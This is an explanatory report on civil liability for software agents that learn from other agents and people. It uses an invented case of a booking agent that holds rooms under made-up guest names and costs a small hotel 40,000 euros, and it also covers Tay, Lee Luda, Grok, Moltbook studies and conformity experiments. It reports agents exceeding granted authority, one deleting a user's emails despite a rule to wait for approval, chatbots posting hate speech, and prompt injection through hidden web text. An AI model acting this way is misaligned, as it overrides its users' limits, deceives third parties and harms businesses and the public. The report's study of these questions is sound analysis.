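# Software agents that learn socially: loss of human control and liability for the harm

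## Software agents, the people behind them, and the basic terms of liability

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and book travel. Some agents also learn socially, which means they change their behaviour because of what they observe in people and other agents or receive from them. An agent that picks up a practice in this way may cause harm that nobody who built, ran or used it chose. A court deciding who must pay the injured person will have to apply rules developed mostly for careless people and faulty goods. Some writers think that in such cases there may be no human whom it would be fair to hold responsible, which they call a responsibility gap.

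### How an agent works

Nearly every current agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce new text in response to the text it receives. By itself, a language model can only produce text. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares a language model to a copilot and an agent to an autopilot. In its example of an overseas holiday, a language model can suggest an itinerary, while an agent would compare destinations, choose one that suits the traveller's tastes and budget, book the flights and rooms, and arrange the visa.

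The difference comes from ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding. This software gives the model a text containing its instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools, and the model writes a reply. If the reply calls for a tool, such as a search for free rooms on 12 August, the software runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then processes the longer text and writes its next step. This loop repeats until the task is finished or a person stops it.

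A model's context is the text it has available at a given moment. Changing the context can completely change an agent's behaviour without changing the model, because the developer sets the numbers inside the model during training and they normally stay fixed while people use it. Context also has a limited size, and software often condenses it when it fills up. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case in which this apparently removed a user's instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, the instruction to wait apparently dropped out when the software condensed the mail, and the agent began deleting. When she later asked whether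 it remembered the rule, the agent replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is only weak evidence that the rule had stayed in the context, because her question had just put it back there.

Persistent memory consists of notes or database entries that the agent stores and can reread after a task has ended and its context is gone. A note from May can therefore influence a booking in August, even if the person who gives the August task has never seen the note.

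An agent's tools determine what it can do to the outside world. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents. With the right login details, an agent can also pay for things, and it can pass work on to subagents. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on an agent that spreads a single task across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

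Lawyers have long used the word "agent" to mean a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, does not treat software as an agent in this sense. In a passage that Kolt quotes, it classifies computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", with the qualifier "at present".

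### How much agents do alone

By late 2026 agents can work alone for hours, and they do best where someone can check the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

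AI models' judgement lags behind their coding ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Booking a hotel room is far easier than these tasks, but deciding whether a decent travel agent would refuse to use a profitable booking trick also takes judgement. A high score on coding tasks is little assurance that a model has it.

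The best figures on how much freedom people give their agents, as distinct from what the agents can do, come from Anthropic and are already somewhat old, covering late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median stretch of work without a human lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest stretches (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. New users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems.

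Anthropic estimated that, in a wider sample of almost a million actions by its customers' agents, 73% had a human involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. Its own model classified the actions, from a partial view of each agent. Human involvement also does not guarantee that an agent follows its instructions. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs.

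### Developer, deployer and user

Three roles recur in disputes about agents. The developer builds the underlying model or the agent. The deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent to work for its own purposes. The user gives the agent a task. One party can hold more than one role. A firm that rents a model and builds its own agent around it is both the agent's developer and its deployer, and a programmer who runs an agent on her own laptop is both deployer and user.

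The developer shapes the model's general tendencies through training. The deployer writes the agent's standing instructions and chooses its tools, its memory and the outside sources it may read. The user sets the goal, often in a single sentence.

These parties also see different things. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link the separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so it may see a thousand actions without seeing the pattern they form. The deployer could see the pattern if it kept records and looked at them, and a user typically sees the result.

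The three roles may involve many more companies. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, lists firms that collect data, train the model, adjust it for a purpose, write the scaffolding and design the interface. An injured person may be unable to prove that any particular firm caused the harm, which lawyers and philosophers call the problem of many hands. The problem gets worse when agents deal with other companies' agents, because every contact adds possible defendants.

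Interface proposes that liability follow control, so that more of it shifts from the user to the developer as the agent becomes more autonomous. Its model is British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the driving seat while the car drives itself. The comparison fits the user well, but it fits less well where there is a deployer between the user and the developer who can change what the agent reads and remembers long after the developer has delivered the model.

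### Liability, fault and proof

Civil liability is a legal duty to remedy harm to someone else, usually by paying money. The injured person brings the claim, whereas in criminal law the state prosecutes and punishes. Tort law is the branch of civil law that allows such a claim even when the two sides have no contract.

An ordinary accident is enough to show how the main rules differ. A bakery's van hits a cyclist.

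If the driver was looking at her phone, the cyclist can sue her for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claim depends largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in her position could have anticipated this type of harm. As Interface explains, courts use industry standards, research and official guidance to decide what care was reasonable. The standard therefore rises as people learn more about a risk.

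The cyclist normally bears the burden of proof, so he loses if the evidence does not persuade the court. He has to show that he suffered harm, that this driver was responsible for it, and that reasonable care would have prevented it. Where fault is very hard to prove for technical reasons, lawmakers and courts sometimes lighten that burden or move it to the defendant.

Even if the bakery itself did nothing wrong, it will usually have to pay, because an employer is legally responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. This rule, called vicarious liability, requires a wrong by the employee, so the bakery is not liable under it if the driver did nothing wrong.

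Perhaps the driver was careful but the brakes failed. Product liability makes a manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or seller, liable for harm from a defective product. Under European Union law, the cyclist would have to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. American courts tend to consider reasonableness when the alleged defect is in the design.

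Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. European product liability is one form. In Germany, the keeper of a motor vehicle also owes compensation for injuries from its operation, even if everyone was careful. In the United States, the classic case is an abnormally dangerous activity such as blasting. Interface describes such a rule as useful when it is clear who should be responsible for a harm but unreasonably hard for the victim to prove what that party did wrong.

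A person can therefore owe compensation without deserving moral blame. Compensation settles who bears a loss, whereas blaming someone means judging their behaviour, usually by what they knew, intended or carelessly ignored. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, rely on this difference in a proposal that Farrar describes. It would sort AI systems roughly as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, by how dangerous the system is and whether it has an owner who can answer for it. The medieval categories, Farrar writes, were "not moral judgments" but practical ways to manage risk. One of the group's cases is MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could lawfully take a share of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had programmed that answer. Under the proposal, the city would still have to correct the mistake and compensate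 anyone harmed by it, whether or not any official deserved a reprimand.

### The hotel example

In an invented example, a travel firm sells hotel stays through a booking agent. The firm built the agent itself, using a language model rented from another company, and gave it persistent memory and tools to search for, book and cancel rooms. The agent's standing instructions are to find customers the room they want at a good price. The firm also lets the agent read an online board where other firms' agents post tips, most of them harmless, such as which hotels confirm bookings overnight.

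In spring the agent comes across a tip about how other agents book popular hotels. They hold several rooms at once at rates with free cancellation, using invented guest names to get round the hotels' limits on bookings per guest. They keep the room the customer finally chooses and cancel the others just before a fee would fall due. The agent tries the method, gets the customer a good room, and saves a note on how it did so. It then does the same for customer after customer, though nobody told it to. Nobody at the travel firm has read the tip or the note, and the customers see only a confirmation of the room they asked for.

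One of the hotels is a family business with 24 rooms. Guests may cancel for free until six in the evening on the day before arrival. All summer the family turns people away because the hotel looks full, and then the cancellations arrive shortly before six, too late to fill most of the rooms again. By the end of the season, 320 room-nights that the family could have sold at 125 euros each have gone empty, a loss of 40,000 euros. Lawyers call lost income like this, which involves no injury or property damage, pure economic loss. It is often harder to recover in tort than the cost of a broken leg or a burnt roof.

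The hotel lost money because the agent reversed those bookings. Anthropic's count of irreversible actions would probably not have included them, since every one was reversible.

The family could think of suing any of five parties:

1. The model's developer, which trained the model and rents it to the travel firm, but did not build the booking agent or choose what it reads.
2. The travel firm, which is the agent's deployer and also assembled it. It selected the tools and allowed access to the board, and it earns money on each stay.
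3. The customer, who is the user and asked for a room. The agent served many customers that summer, and each request accounts for a small part of the loss.
4. The board's operator, which hosts the tips and books nothing.
5. The firms whose agents posted the tip. Whether anyone at those firms knew of the practice is unknown.

At first the family would not know that any of these parties was involved. Its records show a series of late cancellations under names that belong to no real person. Interface calls this problem "invisibility": people often cannot tell that they are dealing with an agent, or whose agent it is, so they do not know whom to hold accountable.

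## What social learning means for a software agent

The booking agent in the hotel example began holding rooms under invented names after it read a tip from other firms' agents. Social learning is a lasting or temporary change in an agent's behaviour caused by what it observes in or receives from people or other agents. To say that the booking agent learned socially is therefore to claim that it would have booked differently for the same request without the tip.

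An order from the user also changes what an agent does, but it is not social learning, because the agent is obeying someone entitled to direct it. A language model's original training on text that people wrote is not social learning either. An agent built on the model has no earlier behaviour for that training to change, and if the training counted, everything a model does would be socially learned.

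Stanford scholars predicted in *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (Stanford HAI, 2021) that people would one day ask "Design or experience?" about a surprising agent, much as they ask "Nature or nurture?" about a person. They imagine an assistant that has lived with its owner for years, overhears a complaint about a coworker and posts vicious lies about the coworker online. They conclude that design and experience almost certainly both contributed, in proportions nobody could determine. For some current agents, the two may be easier to separate than the scholars thought, depending largely on where the agent stores its experience.

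### The four channels

A developer can retrain a model on the conversations people have had with it. The developer collects and filters the conversations, then runs a program that adjusts the numbers inside the model until it is more likely to produce replies like those in the collection. If the booking agent's conversations were included, every agent that uses the model might become a little more likely to hold several rooms at once, including agents at firms that have never seen the booking board. The change would last until the developer trained the model again or withdrew it.

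Normally only the developer can search the training conversations, and searching them may not help much. *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) pointed out that a system can take in more data than any person could sift through, and that its bad behaviour may come from thousands of small things it learned from many people. The model itself is no easier to read, because its contents are, in the Stanford group's words, "mostly enormous matrices of numerical values".

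An agent can also adopt a practice by reading about it. The tip then changes only the booking agent's context, and it stops influencing the agent once the task ends or the software condenses the text and drops the tip. Anyone with a full log can find the tip and rerun the task without it to see whether the agent behaves differently. In practice, the travel firm can do this if it keeps logs, but the family hotel can't, because it has neither the log nor the agent.

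The influence outlasts the task if the agent saves a note in its persistent memory, as the booking agent did. The note stays in a file until someone deletes it or the agent overwrites it. This kind of lasting change is the easiest to find, because the travel firm can open the file and read it in ordinary language. But an agent can easily record a method without recording where it came from.

A skill is a reusable file of instructions or code that one agent can publish and another can install. If the booking trick had circulated as a skill, hundreds of agents could have installed it, and deleting the original would have left their copies in place. Each firm could have read its own copy without knowing how many others existed.

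Finally, a developer can collect answers, or whole records of completed tasks, from one model and train a second model to produce similar ones. Engineers call this distillation. A company might buy the booking agent's records to improve a cheaper agent of its own. The cheaper agent could then start inventing guest names without having read the tip or the note, and deleting both would not stop it. The company could read the records, but they might show only what the booking agent did, not why. The travel firm might not know that the cheaper agent exists. Distillation can also happen by accident, when text that agents have posted online ends up in the training material for the next version of a model.

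### Neighbouring cases

If the booking agent had discovered for itself that holding several rooms gets better results, it would have learned by trial and error. Trial and error is harder to tell apart from social learning when an agent's results depend on another agent. Rachum-Twaig's *Liability for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Robots* describes a Facebook experiment in which two bots, Alice and Bob, were supposed to learn to bargain but began exchanging messages that the developers could not decipher. The bots could have learned by trial and error, each keeping whatever wording got it a better deal, but one could easily have copied the other's odd phrasing as well, which would be social learning. The same difficulty arises with pricing programs that respond to rivals' prices, and with the booking agent, which got the idea from a tip but saved it after a success of its own.

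A developer's update differs from social learning in who chooses the new behaviour. When a company automatically retrains a model on conversations, the company decides that the model will learn, but users supply what it learns. Suppose instead that staff read a few hundred conversations, decide they like how some users haggle, and train the model to haggle that way. Although the behaviour came from users, people at the company examined and chose it, so it is better to treat this as an update.

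People sometimes write text for an agent to read and obey, such as a hidden line in a hotel's web page that tells booking agents to choose that hotel. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Like the tip, it works through the agent's context, but here someone is deliberately using the agent to get a result. Loh, writing about Singapore's criminal law, sees little objection to punishing people who deliberately induce a chatbot to make offensive remarks. Loh distinguishes them from people who influence it innocently, who could hardly foresee the effect. A harder case would be an employee who posts the booking trick as friendly advice, hoping that it will spread until it looks normal. The agents that pick it up have learned socially, because they are adopting a practice rather than obeying a command. The employee's purpose would still matter to his or her own liability.

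Two agents may also behave alike without any contact, because they run on the same model. If forty firms' agents all start holding extra rooms in the same week, the most likely explanation may be that the developer has just released a new version. When an agent reads a tip written by another copy of its model and then does what the tip describes, it is harder to tell whether the tip gave it the idea or it would have done the same anyway. To find out, someone has to give the same task many times to copies that have not read the tip, because a model does not always respond in the same way. Experiments on whether agents influence one another need this kind of comparison.

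### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman and, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, used people's responses to refine its model of conversation for later exchanges. Microsoft advertised this on the bot's website, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

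Users soon began sending Tay racist and sexist remarks. Many of Tay's offensive posts came from a "repeat after me" function, which let a user dictate a sentence. Outsiders do not know whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay picked it up, but either way, a bot that repeats a sentence on request is following an order. However, Scherer and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* both describe Tay going from repeating users to producing offensive material of its own, and Scherer adds that Tay came to do this without anyone goading it. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, mentions posts including a denial of the Holocaust and abuse of a prominent female game developer. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and some 96,000 posts.

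Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". A day later Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published a longer explanation, which is examined in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017). Lee wrote that the company had built in filters, run studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the bot, and that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability. He also accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility.

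Lee and some of the press coverage discussed in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* also mentioned XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot that had been running in China since 2014. XiaoIce had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. If the two bots were much alike, the difference in their behavior came from the people who talked to them, which would support the view that Tay learned its remarks. But the comparison is loose, because the bots worked in different languages, on different platforms and under different rules about public speech.

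Tay's unprompted posts were social learning under the definition. If the Harvard account of its design is right, Tay learned by being retrained on users' conversations. But Microsoft published few details, and some posts may have depended only on the conversation Tay was having at the time. The users' malice also makes the case close to a planted instruction. Some users dictated exactly what Tay would post, while others steered it towards abuse by filling its conversations with abuse, though nobody chose the particular remarks it then made.

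### The extra burden of care

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky define learning software as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. They argue from the case of Tay that developers of any such software that interacts with the public carry "an additional burden of care" beyond what they owe for ordinary software.

Their argument begins with ordinary programs, which programmers test against a specification and which stay fixed after release. If something goes wrong, someone on the team understands the code well enough to trace the error to its cause. Learning software keeps changing after release, so nobody on the team has that understanding, however competent they are. The developers cannot be confident about what the software will do, but they do know that it may surprise them. Microsoft may not have anticipated this particular abuse, the three authors write, but it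 should have anticipated that Tay might behave in unexpected ways. They adapt an old legal maxim and conclude that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

They derive four demands from this:

- Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, preferably with volunteers who have agreed to take part.
- The law should protect the public better, with something like the boards that review university experiments on people.
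- Developers should be unusually open about what they do not know about their system.
- They should test more, filter more and wait longer before anyone outside the development process feels the effects.

The authors also consider human monitoring during the first 24 hours a bare minimum, and they believe it would have kept every offensive post from the public. That would have required someone to read each post before it went out. Tay averaged about 100 posts a minute, so at ten seconds a post, Microsoft would have needed roughly 17 people reading at once. It could have afforded that for a day, but perhaps not for as long as it hoped to run the bot.

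Scherer is more sympathetic to designers. He doubts that anyone could program in all the rules of politeness, which vary with the situation and the culture, and he warns that restricting what a system can learn may also keep it from learning good things. He still expects the law to give developers some duty to guard their systems against corruption, partly because it is hard to trace who taught a system what.

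A further difficulty is that the argument is so general. A developer who knows that some surprise will come still does not know which precaution to take. If every surprise were blameworthy, the only safe course would be not to release learning software. The three authors seem close to accepting this, since they had written in 2011 that they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". The difficulty hardly matters in Tay's case because, as Scherer says, nobody familiar with social media should have been surprised by what Twitter's users did.

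The argument also needs adjusting for an agent like the one in the hotel example. Its language model is as fixed as ordinary software, though much harder to understand, but its notes and the material it reads keep changing, and the travel firm controls both. In 2008 the same three authors had written that buyers, trainers and deployers share the responsibility for avoiding harm, so on their view the travel firm shares it too. This is an ethical view, and a court would still have to decide whether the firm had been negligent.

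### Lee Luda

Loh, like much of the press, treated the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda as a repeat of Tay. The start-up Scatter Lab had given it the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. In January 2021 users shared screenshots of its remarks. PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started ‘really hating’ lesbians* (2021) reports that it claimed to "hate" Black people and said it would "rather die" than have a disability. Scatter Lab suspended the bot and described it as "a childlike AI that has just started talking with people". Some press reports in AI Incident Database's *Incident 106* likewise describe a bot that had been learning, or that users had "taught hate speech".

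Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* summarises the findings of South Korea's data protection regulator on Luda. Scatter Lab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from the messaging app KakaoTalk, which it collected from 600,000 users of two of Scatter Lab's other apps. Luda chose its replies from a store of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so when it insulted someone, it was probably sending a sentence that a real person had once written to somebody else. The people chatting with Luda could influence which sentence it picked, and some manipulated it into sexual conversations, but they had not supplied the sentences.

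Scatter Lab trained Luda on users' conversations, as in the retraining channel. But the conversations came from users of other apps and formed Luda's original behaviour, so its insults were probably not social learning under the definition. Any messages Scatter Lab added after the launch would be a different case if they changed what Luda said. The company's comparison of Luda to a child still learning to talk suggests that the people who talked to it were at fault, whereas the regulator's findings point to decisions Scatter Lab made before anyone had talked to Luda.

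In April 2021 the regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about 92,900 dollars, on Scatter Lab for eight violations of the data protection act, none of which concerned hate speech. The two apps' terms had mentioned "New Service Development", but the regulator considered this too vague for users to expect their private messages to be used in a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub, together with 1,431 messages that revealed names and places.

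Users also sued. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, Scatter Lab planned to destroy the model and the store of replies once the regulator had finished, and the claimants asked for the databases to be preserved because they feared losing their proof. Deleting a model to remove something it should not contain can also destroy the evidence of how it got there.

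On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users. According to Hogan Lovells' *South Korea*, the court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained meaningful consent and rejected its defence that the training was scientific research. The awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won a person (about 73 to 290 dollars), and Scatter Lab appealed, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025). The compensation was for people whose words the company had used, not for people whom Luda had insulted.

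South Korean companies may now be freer to train AI on conversations without consent, according to 방 (2026), in *[디엘지 law 인사이트] 개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?*. In one example from the regulator's 2026 guidance, a company uses conversations with its own AI service to improve that service's answers. This may be lawful without separate consent if, among other things, users could expect it and the company protects their data. Offering a way to opt out helps. From 9 March 2027, companies will also be able to ask the regulator for permission, under strict conditions, to develop AI with personal data they lawfully collected for another purpose. These rules concern the people whose data a model learns from and don't settle who pays if the model learns something harmful.

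### Grok

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised that Saturday. *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) quotes the statement, in which the company blamed an update to software outside the language model. xAI said that for 16 hours old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

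Grok's standing instructions apparently led to its offensive posts. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* reports that one instruction was to "reply to the post just like a human" and another was not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. On this account, Grok had other users' posts in its context when it wrote a reply, and it followed the instruction to answer like a human by writing like an extremist when those users were extremists.

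Musk gave a different explanation on 9 July, when, according to PolitiFact, he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to be manipulated". That suggests users set out to corrupt the bot, as Tay's users had. On xAI's account, Grok could pick up views from people who were merely talking to one another, without anyone trying to corrupt it. Scherer raised this possibility in 2016, writing that an AI might learn from people who did not know it was analysing them.

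If xAI's account is correct, Grok learned socially through its context, and only temporarily. The case also borders on a developer's update, because xAI instructed Grok to match the posts that other people had written. Some of what Grok posted may not have come from users, because an instruction not to worry about giving offence could have produced offensive posts even in a harmless conversation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the company's explanation a flimsy excuse and traces the episode to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the bot.

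The revised instructions tell Grok to assume that posts on X are biased and to avoid engaging with users who seem to be manipulating it. xAI probably thought that users' posts had played a part in what Grok wrote, although a company under attack also has reason to direct attention to its users. A better test of the posts' influence would be to run Grok with its old instructions on conversations with and without extremist posts and compare the replies. Outsiders can read Grok's instructions, which xAI has published, but they know little about its training data, so they cannot easily tell how much of what Grok wrote came from its training.

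## Do agents change each other's behaviour? The evidence

So far, agents seem to influence each other a good deal in laboratory studies, but very little in studies of agents that people run for their own purposes. In a laboratory, researchers decide what each agent reads, so they can compare agents that have seen a tip with agents that have not. They can't make that comparison when they only observe agents run by other people.

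### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for software agents that opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit users, agents post in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. People are only supposed to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails. An agent typically becomes active at intervals of four hours or more, reads part of the site and decides whether to write something. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented in the first eight months. Activity peaked at about 124,000 agents a week soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90%.

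The site is a much larger version of the booking board in the hotel example, so it is a natural place to look for social learning. Li, Li and Zhou looked for it in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) and found almost none. They used a standard program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. This let them measure how far an agent's writing moved over time and what it moved towards.

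The researchers first compared the earlier half of each agent's posts with the later half. The content had shifted only modestly, and in no common direction. Agents moved away from the site's average content as often as towards it.

Next they tested whether votes influenced what an agent posted later. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the high-scoring ones. They then repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled at random among the ten posts. The real scores predicted the agent's later posts no better than the shuffled ones.

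Finally, Li and colleagues tested whether an agent's writing became more like another agent's post after it commented on that post. They compared the 20 posts the agent wrote before the comment with the 20 it wrote afterwards. As a baseline, they used posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Again they found no real difference. They call this "interaction without influence".

The two baselines make this the most careful of the Moltbook studies, but it covers only what agents write about. An agent that had learned to hold rooms under invented names could keep posting about the same subjects as before. The test of comments also misses posts that an agent read without replying, and the test of votes assumes that the agent's software shows it the scores.

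Agents on Moltbook also hold few conversations. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, examined 1.55 million comments and found that 93% were independent responses rather than threaded dialogue. Posts that made statements outnumbered posts that asked questions by about nine to one. Within three weeks, the average number of comments on a post fell from 31.7 to 1.7. These findings are limited evidence against social learning, because an agent can learn without conversing. The booking agent, for example, never replied to the tip. Similarly, one popular Moltbook post described a skill that turns a doctor's newsletter into a podcast, and any agent that read it could have copied the idea without commenting.

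It is also unclear how many posts came from agents acting on their own. An agent that follows its schedule posts at fairly even intervals, while a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used this difference to classify 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. About 15% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Timing is an indirect sign, since a technical fault can also make an agent post irregularly. But if the estimate is even roughly right, every study of the site has to account for human owners, who could hide influence between agents by overriding it, or create the appearance of influence by telling their agents to join in whatever was popular.

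In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the site's first month and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Li, Li and Zhou. Feng and colleagues compared each agent's posts, before and after its most upvoted post, with its own description of its interests. Afterwards, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that were further from their stated interests, which the researchers interpret as a response to social reward. However, agents on Moltbook drifted from their descriptions over time anyway, and the researchers report no comparison with a randomly chosen post in place of the most upvoted one. The change may therefore be part of that general drift rather than a response to upvotes.

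Another of their findings shows how hard it is to tell learning from following orders. On 9 February, accounts published 356,389 near-identical posts to create units of a digital token, 96% of all posts that day. The agents may have copied the practice from one another, or their owners may have told them to join in, and the posts would look the same either way. Feng and colleagues also found that hostility spreads within a thread. After a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. This is an immediate reaction that may not last beyond the thread.

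The most relevant question for the hotel example is whether agents give each other instructions. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that could prompt another agent to act. They counted any post with at least one match for terms such as "use", "run", "should" and "how to". The figure therefore includes all kinds of advice, most of it presumably harmless, and does not measure how much was risky. Other agents were more likely to reply with a warning to these posts than to other posts, although endorsements outnumbered warnings across the site. Manik and Wang interpret this pattern as an early form of social regulation. They had no data on whether any agent followed an instruction or held back because of a warning.

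### Conformity in groups of identical agents

The clearest evidence of influence comes from a much simpler setting. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposed opinions, such as gun rights against gun control and pizza against pasta. In a typical run, 50 copies of one model each start with one of the two opinions. The researchers pick a copy at random, show it a list of the other 49 copies and their opinions, and ask it to choose which opinion to support. They record the answer and repeat this many times. The copies don't remember earlier rounds.

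One formula fitted the answers of almost all the models on almost all the pairs:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Call the two opinions A and B.

- P(m) is the probability that the agent picks A.
- m is the balance of opinion in the group, the share that holds A minus the share that holds B. It is 1 if everyone holds A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone holds B.
- h is the model's own leaning. It is positive if the model prefers A and negative if it prefers B.
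- β is the strength of conformity. At zero the agent answers at random, and the higher it is, the more closely the agent follows the majority.
- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and halving the result gives a probability.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2, so the model leans slightly towards A. If its peers are evenly split, m is 0 and β(m + h) is 0.4. The tanh of 0.4 is about 0.38, so the agent picks A about 69% of the time. If 90% of its peers hold B, m is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and β(m + h) is −1.2. The tanh is now about −0.83, so the agent picks A only about 8% of the time. The model and its leaning are the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the change in the list it reads.

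Each answer becomes part of the list that the next agent reads, so a large enough majority can keep growing. With the same values, suppose 60% of the group holds B. An agent asked at that moment picks A half the time, which is more than the 40% who hold A, so A's share grows. If 80% hold B, the agent picks A only about 17% of the time, which is less than the 20% who hold it, so A's share shrinks. The threshold is about 71% for B. Once B passes it, B's share grows to about 94% and stays there, because each agent then picks A about 6% of the time, which matches the share who already hold it.

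A group can get stuck in this way only if conformity is strong enough compared with the model's leaning. De Marzo and colleagues derive the limit from the physics of magnets, where the same equation describes how atoms line up with their neighbours. Conformity β must be greater than 1, and the size of h must be less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh reverses tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. A group with a leaning of 0.2 can therefore stay tipped, while one with a leaning of 0.3 returns to A from any starting point.

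The researchers checked this by adding "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion, and later removing them. On one pair of opinions about gender, 35 stubborn agents brought a group of 50 copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B round to their opinion, and the group kept it after they were removed. On renewable against non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In some other cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group's size were enough to change its opinion permanently. The group can keep an opinion without any agent remembering it, because each agent reads the others' current answers. Resetting one agent would therefore do little, since it would read the same answers as before, and testing that agent alone would show its ordinary leaning.

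Gemma can get stuck on over 60% of the opinion pairs, a small Gemini model on about 60%, and a small ChatGPT model on about 30%. The "misalignment" in the title means only that a group holds the opinion opposite to the one it reaches from an even start, whether or not that opinion is harmful. Each agent sees only its peers' names and opinions, with no arguments, task or consequences, and the commercial models ran with their step-by-step reasoning off or at a minimum. An agent might therefore copy the majority simply because it has no other information to go on.

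### Changed traits after competitive games

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play five rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if all cooperate. The agents could exchange messages before each decision. Before and after the game, they answered yes-or-no questions that measured 12 traits, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people).

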